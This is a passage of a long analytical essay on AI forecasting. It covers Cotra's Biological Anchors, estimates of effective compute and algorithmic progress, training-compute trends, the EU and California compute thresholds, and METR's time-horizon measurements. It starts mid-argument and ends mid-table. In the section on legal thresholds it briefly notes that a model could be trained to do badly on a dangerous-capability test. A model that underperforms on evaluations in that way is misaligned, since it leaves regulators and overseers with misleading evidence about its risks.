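The new requirement is also less certain than the new growth rates. Crox drew on a METR benchmark of research engineering and on interviews with AI researchers, but admitted that the share of work AI could automate was hard to estimate from data. Starting from 1% instead of 2.5% changes little, but widening the gap from six orders of magnitude to eight, as he did in his most cautious scenario, raises the requirement to 10³⁵ FLOP.

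Crox kept Cotra's unit, effective compute, but stopped using the brain to decide how much was enough. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, reportedly also kept her framework but put in his own estimate of the requirement. Their work supports effective compute as a unit forecasters can project, but not the brain as an anchor.

### What algorithmic progress can hide

Effective compute can account for gains that older units miss, but this also makes it hard to test. Researchers infer algorithmic progress from falls in the training compute needed to reach a fixed score, so anything else that raises scores, such as better data, tends to be counted as algorithmic progress. If models improve faster than training compute can explain, the measured rate of algorithmic progress rises, and effective compute still seems to track capability.

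Reasoning models improve their answers by using more inference compute to write out long chains of thought before answering. Each early generation of GPT took roughly 100 times the training compute of the last, but GPT-5 probably took less than ten times as much as GPT-4. A forecaster can credit the rest of GPT-5's improvement to algorithms, or conclude that measuring only training compute leaves out an important input, inference compute.

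Alexander sees a bend in METR's results around 2024, when reasoning models appeared, but thinks it is too small to explain Cotra's error. Some critics reply that reasoning is exactly the kind of new method Yudkowsky expected. Others estimate that it brought about two years of extra progress at almost no cost, but that this won't happen again because very long reasoning soon costs more than hiring a person. At 10.7× a year, two years is a factor of 114, or about two of the twelve orders of magnitude, which is too little to explain most of the error. Still, a forecast in training FLOP could include this gain only by counting it as something else.

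If algorithms improve at very different rates on easy and hard tasks, no single number converts FLOP into effective FLOP. One reader asked Alexander whether progress on hard tasks would eventually slow too. He replied that it might get harder to keep reducing the compute needed for a given level of ability, while progress at the frontier need not slow. He may be right, but Cotra estimated the compute needed for a given level of ability, so her forecast depends on the rate that he said might decline.

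In Yudkowsky's terms, algorithmic progress is growth in knowledge, and people badly underestimated it. That error supports his view that a forecast based on computing power can fail because its author knows too little about knowledge. But Epoch AI's rough measurement of algorithmic progress greatly improved the forecast, which counts against his view that knowledge was too hard to quantify.

### Averaging the anchors

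Alexander defends the strange anchors by arguing that they made little difference. The highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out, and a forecast that uses only the medium horizon gives nearly the same date. He can't tell whether the agreement came from good method or luck.

Averaging helps when several estimates of the same thing are wrong in unrelated ways, because some of the errors cancel. The same thing happens when someone estimates the number of car dealerships in the United States by multiplying five guesses. If each guess is too high or too low by a factor of two at random, the answer is typically wrong by a factor of about five, not 32. But the anchors are rival accounts of how much training AI needs, and at most a few of them can be roughly right. One critic compared averaging them to forecasting next year's economic growth by averaging the effects of the Second Coming and an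 alien arrival, a method that would deserve no more trust if it happened to give a plausible number.

Five of the six anchors also use an estimate of the brain's speed, so an error in that estimate moves all five in the same direction. Only the evolution anchor, which starts from the nervous system of a worm, would be unaffected.

The weights did matter in the early part of the forecast, and the balance does not protect that part from error. Cotra's model gave a probability of less than 10% to dates as early as the current median. Using a range of growth rates, as Hobbhahn suggested, would have helped more than adding another anchor, because a gap of twelve orders of magnitude takes 32 years to close at 2.4× a year and 12 years at 10.7×.

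The average can't yet count as a success in any case. Nobody has confirmed that 10³⁵ FLOP is enough, or that it is necessary.

### METR's tasks and Cotra's horizons

Alexander rules out the short anchor because, when he wrote in February 2026, AI systems could already do most tasks that take people seconds and would soon manage some that take a day. He treats the length of the tasks a finished model can do as the length of its training lessons.

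Suppose a model that does six-hour tasks had to learn from training examples six hours long. Cotra's formula would then require about 8 × 10²⁸ FLOP for a model with 100 billion parameters and 5 × 10³⁰ for one with a trillion. Growing at 10.7× a year, effective compute would have reached about 10²⁹ FLOP by early 2026, which is enough for the smaller model, but the larger one would need 50 times as much. Companies rarely publish the sizes of their leading models, so it is unclear whether METR's results are consistent with the formula.

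Developers also train language models first on text, with feedback after every token, and then on longer tasks. Cotra had described such mixtures, in which a small amount of training on long tasks might be enough. A proper test of the effect of delayed feedback would keep the model the same and vary only the delay, as in the puzzle-game experiment she proposed.

Alexander also argues that AI will not need horizons of years. He suggests that employees of AI companies may stay for less than a year and still complete long projects between them. They can do this because they leave behind code, papers and colleagues who remember their work. AI agents can also leave notes for their successors, but the argument assumes that these notes are good enough for the successors to continue the work.

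Alexander cites a guess by the AI Futures team that AI would need a time horizon of a few weeks to a few months to start seriously improving itself. If the same were true of Cotra's horizon, a one-month lesson would need 80 times the compute of the nine-hour lesson in her medium anchor. That would delay the date by 3.4 years at a growth rate of 3.6× a year, or by 1.8 years at 10.7×. So if METR's results bear on Cotra's horizons as Alexander supposes, correcting those horizons makes her forecast later rather than earlier.

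### Other explanations

Cotra's forecast for spending was one of the most accurate parts of her report. Her defenders therefore don't need to argue, as some do, that she could not have foreseen the investment boom that followed ChatGPT.

A less charitable explanation is that social pressure determined the answer. According to *Biological Anchors* (Alexander, 2022), Open Philanthropy had $20 billion and probably controlled most of the money in AI safety. Critics suspect that such an institution will get a long, careful report whose conclusion doesn't shock it. They argue that if Cotra had used a higher rate of algorithmic progress, she would have adjusted some other number until the date looked reasonable. They attribute this to the motivated reasoning that affects most people, not to dishonesty.

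Alexander replies that Cotra had little freedom, because Hernandez and Brown had published almost the only usable study of algorithmic efficiency. The critics respond that she could have adjusted many other numbers, since her 2022 revision shortened the forecast in several other ways.

The size of Cotra's adjustment is some evidence for Alexander's view. Hernandez and Brown's halving time of 16 months means progress of 1.7× a year. Using that rate instead of her 1.3× shortens the 21.6-year wait to 18 years, and using Epoch AI's 3× shortens it to 13.1. Her own judgement therefore added less than four years to the wait, while relying on the only good study available added about five. This doesn't rule out pressure on her other choices, and it is hard to think of evidence that would.

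Forecasters may also favor dates that are near enough to matter but too far away to embarrass them soon. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive and found that over a third put it 15 to 25 years away. Cotra's original date of 2052 was 32 years away and Crox's 2030 was only five, so both fall outside that range. Cotra's revised date of 2040 was 18 years away and Davidson's 2043 was 20, which puts both inside it. But a date can fall in the range for good reasons, so the pattern can't show which forecasts are wrong.

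### The evidence in December 2026

The best evidence that 2052 is too late is the growth that has already happened. At 10.7× a year, effective compute reaches about 5 × 10²⁹ FLOP at the end of 2026. Even if growth then slowed to 2.5× a year, effective compute would reach 10³⁵ FLOP, the amount at which Cotra's forecast reaches even odds, in about 2040. With that slowdown, 2052 would be the right date only if the requirement were nearly 10⁴⁰ FLOP, almost 100,000 times as much. Cotra allowed for requirements that high but thought them unlikely.

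Growth in spending on compute shows little sign of slowing so far. In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that this spending was rising 4× a year at Anthropic and 3× at OpenAI, though the figures include the compute used to run models. Alexander wrote in February that AI's contribution to its own development had barely begun to affect progress. By November METR attributed most of a recent speed-up in Anthropic's progress to that contribution, which makes Davidson's feedback loop more plausible.

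The evidence about the requirement is much weaker, consisting mainly of what current systems can do and forecasters' guesses about how much further they have to go. World output is not growing at 20–30% a year, so Cotra's target has not been reached, and her median date is still 25 years away. Her model gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, so even arrival in 2030 would be unlikely but possible under her forecast.

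How late Cotra's date looks depends on the target. Alexander notes that Epoch AI still expects the whole economy to be automated in the 2040s, partly because the last parts of many jobs will be hard to automate and partly because people may resist. Early in 2026, Cotra reportedly thought human-level AI was very likely within ten years but expected it to have only limited effects by 2030. Her 2052 date was for when a project could probably afford to train a transformative model. It looks much too late for that, but it is still a reasonable guess for when economic growth will be ten times faster.

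## Training compute as a measure of frontier models, 2018–2026

Cotra underestimated how fast effective compute would grow. Two years before her report, anyone extrapolating the best-known figures for training compute would have overestimated its growth. OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown 11.5× a year. The total increase was more than 300,000-fold, compared with about sevenfold if compute had doubled every two years.

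The unit in OpenAI's chart *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* is the compute used to train a single model. OpenAI expected this to track the power of the best models more closely than chip speed or data centre size would. Its researchers counted a network's operations where they could, and otherwise multiplied the number of chips by their speed, the training time and an assumed efficiency. For AlexNet, which trained on two graphics cards for five or six days, the two methods gave 4.7 × 10¹⁷ and 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP.

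OpenAI thought it would be a mistake to be confident that the trend would stop soon, because chip start-ups were promising cheaper hardware and companies could buy far more chips if the results justified it. A month later, Greg Brockman, one of the company's founders, told a committee of the US Congress (*Testimony of Mr. Greg Brockman*) that OpenAI expected the trend to continue and that existing technology allowed substantial yearly increases for at least five more years. He left open whether this would be enough for artificial general intelligence.

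### From AlphaGo Zero to GPT-4

The last point on OpenAI's chart was AlphaGo Zero, from October 2017. Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, gives its training compute as 1,860 petaflop/s-days, or 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP. GPT-4 came out 65 months later, so at OpenAI's rate the largest training run should by then have reached

1.6 × 10²³ × 2^(65/3.4) ≈ 9 × 10²⁸ FLOP

Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the extrapolation is about 4,300 times too high. The estimate relies on second-hand reports, and Epoch AI's *Estimation* allows for an error of up to 31-fold in either direction. The extrapolated figure is still about 140 times the top of that range.

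Carey explained in July 2018 why the trend could not last. He put the cost of AlphaGo Zero, including preliminary experiments, at about $10 million. Computing was becoming ten times cheaper only every four to 12 years, so almost all the growth had to come from higher spending. He estimated that spending per experiment would reach the limit for companies, about $20 billion, within five years, and the limit for the US government, 1% of national output, a year or so later. By his figures, a run of 9 × 10²⁸ FLOP in March 2023 would have cost between $250 billion and $2 trillion.

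The slowdown came well before companies reached that limit. Lyzhov (2021), in *AI and compute trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, counted about ten doublings of the largest training run between 2015 and 2018 but less than one in the next three years. Staying on OpenAI's trend would have required a run about 100 times the size of GPT-3's.

In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) studied 123 systems, compared with OpenAI's 15. They found that the compute used to train ordinary models had doubled about every six months since 2010. In late 2015 a few large companies began training models with 10 to 100 times as much compute as the others, and the compute for these larger models then doubled about every ten months. OpenAI had drawn one trend line through both groups, so a sudden jump in spending looked like faster growth.

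| Doubling time | Where the rate comes from | Extrapolated to GPT-4's release | Compared with Epoch AI's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4 months | OpenAI, 2012–2018 | 9 × 10²⁸ FLOP | 4,300 times too high |
| 5.7 months | Sevilla and colleagues, ordinary models | 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 20 times too high |
| 9.9 months | Sevilla and colleagues, largest models | 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP | About 30% too low |
| 24 months | Moore's law | 10²⁴ FLOP | 20 times too low |

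The ten-month rate does best, but Sevilla and colleagues had four more years of data than OpenAI. They based the rate on only 16 models and were not confident that the largest models formed a separate group.

The starting point is also uncertain. Epoch AI now lists AlphaGo Zero at 6.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, about 250 times less than OpenAI's figure. The difference probably depends on whether the count includes the millions of games the program played against itself to produce its training data, which took far more computation than adjusting the network. With the lower figure, compute doubled every 5.8 months between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero. Some of the rapid growth does not depend on the AlphaGo Zero figure, however. Google's translation system of September 2016 used 14,000 times as much compute as AlexNet had four years earlier, a doubling every three and a half months.

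### What faster growth implies

People often took OpenAI's chart as a sign that very capable AI was closer than they had thought. In *Reinterpreting "AI and Compute"*, Garfinkel pointed out that it could equally mean such AI was further away. Researchers already knew how much AI had improved since 2012. If that improvement had taken far more compute than they realised, each extra unit of compute was producing less progress than they had supposed. Growth in compute that depended on rising budgets would also end sooner.

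A forecaster who raises the growth rate g in the formula for a forecast date may therefore also have to raise the requirement R. Garfinkel allowed an exception for requirements based on the brain, since those don't depend on recent progress in AI. In that case faster growth does bring the date forward, provided the requirement is right.

Carey calculated one such requirement, finding that running a brain simulation at 10¹⁸ FLOP/s for 18 years would take about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. On OpenAI's trend, the largest experiment would have reached that within three and a half years, by about the start of 2022. xAI's Grok 4 came close in July 2025, with an estimated 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, but it did not have the general abilities of an 18-year-old. Carey had attached the condition that the AI learn as efficiently as a person, and that condition was not met. OpenAI's trend put the milestone about three and a half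 years too early, but correcting the growth rate would not have made the milestone a good sign of human-level AI.

The most recently measured growth rate is well below OpenAI's but above Moore's law. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated on 5 November 2026, reports that training compute for frontier language models has grown 5× a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. Training costs have risen 3.5× a year, and a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much chip performance each year. Part of the growth in compute has come from longer training runs, which Epoch AI expects to reach an economic limit of about nine months around 2027. After that, developers would need to add chips faster to keep compute growing at the same rate.

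Estimates for individual models have become scarcer. Epoch AI's summary of its findings lists Grok 4 as the largest known training run. If training compute grew 5× a year, the largest run would reach about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP by the end of 2026, but the same kind of extrapolation failed after 2018. When developers publish too little about a model, Epoch AI sometimes infers its training compute from its benchmark scores. It warns researchers to exclude these estimates from studies of how compute relates to benchmark scores, because the estimates were themselves derived from those scores.

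### How researchers estimate effective compute

The usual starting point for estimating effective compute is *Algorithmic progress in language models*, whose researchers analysed 231 models from 2012 to 2023, using scores for how well each predicted standard collections of text. They began with the Chinchilla formula for loss and let the parameters N and training tokens D grow with the calendar:

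effective N = N × e^(a × years)

effective D = D × e^(b × years)

If a model from 2020 predicts text better than its size (N) and training data (D) would have allowed in 2014, the difference is attributed to a and b, the fitted annual growth rates of effective model size and effective data. Because compute is proportional to N × D, the two rates add, and effective compute doubles every 0.69/(a + b) years. The best estimate of this doubling time was 8.4 months.

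Over nine years, a doubling time of 8.4 months gives a gain of about 7,400-fold. The better-known figure of 22,000-fold, for 2014 to 2023, uses a slightly faster rate, which combines the ten versions of the calculation that predicted the data best. The 95% range for the doubling time is about five to 14 months, which over nine years gives gains from about three million-fold down to about 200-fold.

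The researchers never observed a gain of even 10,000-fold between two actual models. Newer models usually had both more compute and better methods, so the effects of the two are hard to separate. The researchers warned that some innovations might help only large models, so their result did not mean that modern methods could make a tiny model as good as a big one.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* measured how much compute small networks needed to reach the same loss with and without particular innovations. Most of the innovations saved less than half the compute. The savings also overlapped, so the innovations together reduced the compute needed 7.9-fold, rather than the 21.7-fold predicted by multiplying their separate gains.

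The transformer, the network design behind almost all current language models, behaved differently. It replaced an older design called the LSTM, and its advantage grew with the size of the training run. A simple formula shows why. Suppose that the reducible part of the loss falls as C⁻ᵖ with the old design and C⁻ᑫ with the new one, where C is training compute. To match the new design, the old one needs more compute by a factor proportional to

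C^(q/p − 1)

If q equals p, the factor is constant, so a single multiplier works at every scale. If q is 20% larger than p, increasing compute a millionfold makes the new design's advantage 16 times as large.

Estimates of what the transformer saved differ accordingly.

| How researchers measured the gain | Compute saved by the transformer |
|---|---|
| Statistical fit to 231 language models | 7.2-fold |
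| Translation from English to French | 61-fold |
| Small training runs, easier target | 7.9-fold |
| Small training runs, harder target | 29-fold |
| Extrapolated to the compute of 2017 | 77-fold |
| Extrapolated to the compute of 2023 | 352-fold |

(The first row comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, which also cites the translation result, by Hernandez and Brown. The other rows come from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, and the last assumes that developers chose model sizes by the rule of Kaplan and colleagues.)

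*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* estimates that all the innovations together produced a gain of about 20-fold for a run of 10¹⁶ FLOP and 3,360-fold for one of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. A forecaster who applied the 22,000-fold gain to the smaller run would estimate its effective compute at 2.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, rather than the 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP implied by the 20-fold gain. At a growth rate of 3.6× a year, that error would move a forecast date by five and a half years.

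The choice of an older method for comparison matters just as much. Suppose developers keep training larger mixture-of-experts transformers. Their efficiency appears to improve by 63% a year relative to LSTMs, because the gap widens as training runs grow, but shows no improvement relative to ordinary transformers, over which their advantage stays twofold.

The largest transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters, so the figures for 2023 are extrapolated across several orders of magnitude. They also depend on how well the researchers tuned the LSTMs, and they leave out everything invented after 2023. Long-range forecasts require even more extrapolation. Cotra's depends on how much algorithms improve on 2020 methods for a training run of around 10³⁵ FLOP, 13 orders of magnitude above the largest scale in this analysis. Nobody knows whether an estimate of 3× a year for algorithmic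 progress would be too high or too low for a run that large.

### How GPT-5 improved with less training compute

GPT-4.5 was OpenAI's largest known model when it came out in February 2025. Its training took an estimated 2.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times as much as GPT-4's. According to an Epoch AI analyst quoted in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, OpenAI probably thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet. GPT-5 followed in August and did better than GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5 very likely took less compute to train.

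Developers train language models in two stages. In pre-training, a model learns to predict a vast amount of text. In post-training, developers improve its behaviour, increasingly through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. Until 2024, most language models used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Then developers found ways to train models to reason at length, and post-training became a much better use of additional compute.

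In a hypothetical example from Epoch AI, a developer that had spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on older kinds of post-training could use the new methods to reach the same performance with $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training. A forecaster who measured only total training compute would conclude that the developer had regressed by a factor of nine.

Total training compute can also obscure growth in post-training. When post-training uses 1% as much compute as pre-training, tripling it raises the total by only 2%, yet Epoch AI estimated that tripling post-training compute was at least as useful as tripling pre-training compute.

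OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to GPT-4.5, but experiments on a model that large are slow and expensive, and reinforcement learning needs suitable problems, which take time to build. OpenAI also faced pressure from competitors. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI therefore improved a smaller model as much as it could in the time available.

After GPT-4, the most capable models were often not the ones trained with the most compute. Over the next two and a half years, the largest training runs grew by about 5× a year, but most of the best models were trained with less than three times as much compute as GPT-4.

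Epoch AI expected the divergence to be temporary. By one estimate, post-training compute was growing tenfold every four months, and at that rate it would soon make up much of total training compute. Further gains would then require larger training runs again, so Epoch AI guessed that GPT-6 would take more compute than GPT-4.5. If so, training compute failed as a measure of capability during a change of method and may become useful again afterwards, though it would still have misled anyone who used it in 2025.

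OpenAI's total research compute probably rose even as its final training run shrank. Epoch AI estimates that the company spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024 and $9 billion in 2025. Most of that paid for experiments, which are left out when only the final run is counted. A larger model may also have written some of the text used to train a smaller one, and it isn't clear whether the larger model's compute should be counted too. The same problem arises with AlphaGo Zero, whose training compute figure changes 250-fold depending on whether self-play is included.

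None of these counts includes the compute used to run the finished model. A model with 100 billion active parameters performs about 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP for each token it writes. An answer of 500 tokens therefore takes about 10¹⁴ FLOP, while one that follows 50,000 tokens of reasoning takes about 10¹⁶. The second may solve a problem that the first gets wrong, although the training compute is identical. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* cites an estimate that the switch to reasoning models was equivalent to a tenfold increase in pre-training compute, at a substantially higher cost per answer.

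### Legal thresholds at 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP

Lawmakers use training compute to decide which models need special rules. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and so poses systemic risk, if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Its developer must then evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It places its heaviest duties on developers of such models whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million.

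Both laws count compute used after the first training run. California's law includes later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications. The preamble to the EU law also mentions the compute used to generate synthetic training data. Neither threshold counts the compute people use to run the model after release.

Epoch AI's list of notable models up to September 2025 includes 21 whose estimated training compute is above the European threshold. Only three of them, Grok 3, GPT-4.5 and Grok 4, are above the Californian one.

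| Model | Release | Estimated training FLOP | Above 10²⁵ (EU) | Above 10²⁶ (California) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |
| Mistral Large | February 2024 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 4.0 × 10²⁴ | No | No |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 2.1 × 10²⁶ | Yes | Yes |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | Yes | Yes |
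| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | No | No |

(These are outside estimates, and Epoch AI records fine-tuning separately, so a model near a threshold could legally fall on the other side of it.)

DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, scored close to OpenAI's o1 on mathematics and coding tests, yet its estimated training compute is less than half the European threshold. Mistral Large, a much weaker model, is just above that threshold. GPT-5 may have fallen below the Californian threshold of 10²⁶ operations, since it probably took less compute than GPT-4.5, which used only about twice that much. OpenAI would still count as a frontier developer because of GPT-4.5, but developers must publish a report when releasing a model only if that model is above the threshold.

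Fixed thresholds also change in meaning as the technology improves. Grok 4 cost around $500 million to train, or about $100 million for every 10²⁶ FLOP. At that rate, training a model to the European threshold costs roughly $10 million. If chips keep improving at their recent pace, that cost will halve every 1.7 years, and more companies will cross the threshold with models far behind the frontier. Better methods also let developers train more capable models without crossing it. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* suggests that these methods help small training runs less than the usual rate of algorithmic progress implies, but distillation and reasoning can still give a small model abilities that once required a large one.

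The case for keeping the thresholds is mostly practical. Developers have to reserve chips and plan a training run in advance, so they know roughly how much compute a model will take before it exists and can be benchmarked. The EU law uses this advance knowledge by requiring developers to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold. In 2018, OpenAI similarly chose to study compute because algorithms and data were harder to track.

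Training compute is also harder to manipulate than a test score. A developer could train a model to do badly on a dangerous-capability test or choose an easy test, whereas cutting training compute usually makes the model worse. A threshold in FLOP exempts most universities and small companies without requiring regulators to test every model. Developers can calculate their training compute from their own records of chips and training time, without the 31-fold uncertainty in an outsider's estimate of GPT-4's training compute.

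Distillation weakens the argument about manipulation, because a developer can do most of the computation in one model and sell another distilled from it. The EU counts the compute used to generate synthetic data, but this only partly solves the problem. The more basic objection is that the public cares about what a model can do, and DeepSeek-R1 is very capable even though its training compute was far below California's threshold.

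That objection is stronger against a threshold that alone decides which models are covered than against one that decides which models to examine first. Under the EU law, a developer can argue that a model above 10²⁵ FLOP poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold based on its benchmark results, number of users and other evidence, and it can change the threshold. California's definition cannot include a capable model below 10²⁶ FLOP, but the state's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and recommend changes to the legislature.

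## Task length as a unit, 2025–2026

A forecaster who counts training compute still has to estimate what models can do with a given amount of it, and with GPT-5 that estimate changed within months. METR's time horizon, introduced in March 2025, instead measures what models can do, using the length of tasks, in human working time, at which a model has a 50% success rate.

METR chose length, according to its paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), because AI agents often had the skills and knowledge for each step but struggled to string many steps together.

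The time horizon measures a task's length by how long it takes a human. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they get right, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model works alone for two hours. The time horizon also differs from Cotra's effective horizon length, which concerns training.

### From timed experts to a 50% line

METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, who have about five years' experience on average, and asks them to finish each task as fast as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI. METR takes the geometric mean of their successful times, which gives one very slow attempt less influence than an ordinary average would. If nobody succeeded at a task, or nobody tried it, a researcher estimates the time. Each model then attempts each task about six to eight times, and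 a program marks every attempt as a pass or a fail.

METR fits a logistic curve to these results, using the logarithm of the human time. This is the same as

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the human time for the task, and h and β are numbers fitted to each model. When t equals h, the chance is 50%, so h is the time horizon. β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β).

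Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had a 50% horizon of 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes. Those figures imply a slope, β, of about 0.6. With that slope, the logistic curve predicts 98% success on one-minute tasks, 81% on one-hour tasks and 40% on 24-hour tasks. A model with a 12-hour horizon can still fail at many tasks that are much shorter.

A model can also succeed or fail consistently on individual tasks whose length is close to its 50% horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest, so something other than length decided most of those outcomes.

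### Month-long tasks and AI 2027

The first version of the suite had 170 tasks, from questions that take a person about a second to projects that take eight hours or more. METR used it to compare models released from 2019 onwards. The best models of early 2025 nearly always succeeded on tasks that took people less than four minutes, but less than 10% of the time on tasks that took more than about four hours. From 2019 to early 2025, the longest horizon doubled about every seven months.

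METR's researchers extrapolated this trend and concluded that, if it held for real software work, AI would be able to do many month-long software tasks within five years. Earlier forecasters did the same calculation with FLOP instead of hours. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 56 minutes in February 2025. Reaching a working month, about 167 hours, would take 7.5 more doublings. At seven months per doubling, that is 52 months, which points to the middle of 2029.

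Measuring capability by task length removed one source of error. Forecasters no longer had to base the requirement R on the brain, because a month-long task needs a one-month horizon by definition. Each new model could also be measured in the same unit as the forecast. But forecasters who wanted a date for human-level AI still had to decide what task length would be enough and whether software tasks could represent all other tasks.

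*AI 2027*, the scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three others published in April 2025, extended the trend using 80% horizons and assumed that each doubling would take less time than the one before. It forecast that by March 2027, AI would complete software tasks that take a skilled person years.

Shrinking doublings change the arithmetic completely. Suppose that the first one takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the last. The total time for all of them, however many there are, is

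4 / (1 − 0.9) = 40 months

so the horizon becomes infinite in just over three years. At a constant doubling time it never does. One argument for the assumption is that somebody who can do a year-long project needs few new skills to do a two-year one, whereas going from a minute to two minutes may take several. METR's answer was that an exponential fitted its data up to March 2025 much better than a curve that reaches infinity at a fixed date.

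Early results were well below the *AI 2027* line. A discussion under *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) compared the two in August 2025, when GPT-5 had an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. One commenter read the scenario's graph as showing four hours by the end of the year, and took the gap as strong evidence against the accelerating curve. Another noted that the scenario had expected 85% on SWE-bench, a test of fixing faults in real software, by the end of August, while the best model had 75%.

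In February 2026, Opus 4.6 still had an 80% horizon of only 70 minutes. At one doubling every 3.6 months, the horizon would reach four hours around August 2026, so this part of the forecast was about seven or eight months too early. Some of the shortfall may come from METR's choice of curve, since alternative fits can double a recent model's 80% horizon, which would raise Opus 4.6's to a little over two hours. As of December 2026, the scenario's date for year-long tasks had not yet passed.

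Other forecasters had also expected more from 2025. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had seen reasonably strong arguments for a 50% horizon of eight hours by August 2025, because companies were greatly expanding reinforcement learning. GPT-5 reached about a quarter of that. He put the doubling time for 2025 at about 135 days, compared with 210 historically, and concluded that progress was somewhat, but not much, faster than before.

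### Cotra's median for the end of 2026

Ajeya Cotra, who had since joined METR, made her own forecast on 14 January 2026. In November 2025 Claude Opus 4.5 had reached a horizon of about five hours. At one doubling every seven months, 13 more months would give

5 × 2^(13/7) ≈ 18 hours

by December 2026. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, explains that she went somewhat higher, to a median of 24 hours, because progress might have sped up. She gave a 20% chance to less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance to more than about 40.

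METR soon published a revised suite, Time Horizon 1.1, which made a speed-up look much more likely. It had 228 tasks, and the number that took eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% to more than three and a half hours, so part of the disappointment in August 2025 had come from the old tasks. Opus 4.5's horizon rose from the four hours and 50 minutes given in AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026) to five hours and 20 minutes. The horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%.

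Estimates for older models fell and those for newer models rose, which made the trend steeper. The doubling time dropped from 165 days to 131 for models since 2023, and was 89 days for models since 2024. METR thought the new tasks probably came from a slightly different range of difficulty, and treated the change as a natural result of adding tasks without a strict rule for choosing them.

| Doubling time | Where the rate comes from | Horizon in December 2026, from 5 hours in November 2025 | Reaches a working month (167 hours) | Reaches a working year (2,000 hours) |
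|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | First suite, 2019–2025 | 18 hours | Late 2028 | Late 2030 |
| 4.3 months | Time Horizon 1.1, models since 2023 | 41 hours | September 2027 | December 2028 |
| 3.6 months | METR's November 2026 update | 61 hours | May 2027 | June 2028 |
| 2.9 months | Time Horizon 1.1, models since 2024 | 110 hours | Early 2027 | December 2027 |

Cotra's median implied one doubling every 5.7 months. The post-2023 trend alone would have given about 40 hours, the top of her central range. She had underestimated the growth rate, as she had in Biological Anchors.

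Cotra gave up the forecast on 5 March, seven weeks after making it. Opus 4.6 had come out two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and METR estimated its time horizon at about 12 hours. Even at the old rate of one doubling every seven months, a horizon of 12 hours in February would grow to 32 by December. Cotra now guessed that the true horizon at the end of the year would be over 100 hours, if anyone could measure it. To go from Opus 4.5's five hours to 100 in 13 months, the horizon would have to double every three months.

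She didn't take the 12 hours literally, since the 95% interval ran from 5.3 hours to 66. A time horizon of 5.3 hours that doubled every seven months would reach only 14 hours by December, so the estimate alone did not rule out her first forecast. She gave more weight to the individual results. Of the suite's 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time. Agents had also written a web browser and a C compiler and moved a large game to a new platform, projects that would each take one person weeks or months. Those projects had unusually exact specifications, which made them easier to hand to an agent than the tasks in METR's suite.

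Both of her forecasts are hard to score. If the horizon doubled every 3.6 months, the rate in METR's November update, it would reach about 61 hours in December 2026. That is two and a half times the median of her first forecast but well short of her second.

### A ruler with too few marks at the top

METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 that take eight hours or more. The other times were estimates, and no task was longer than 30 hours. When a model passes most of the long tasks, there is little data to constrain the upper part of the curve.

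The upper end of the interval for Opus 4.6 is 12 times the lower end, a difference of 3.6 doublings. That is about 13 months of progress at the 3.6-month doubling time and 25 months at the seven-month doubling time. In a March 2026 analysis for METR, Alexander Barry tested how much several reasonable changes to the method affected the result.

| Change to the analysis | 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
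| None | 12 hours |
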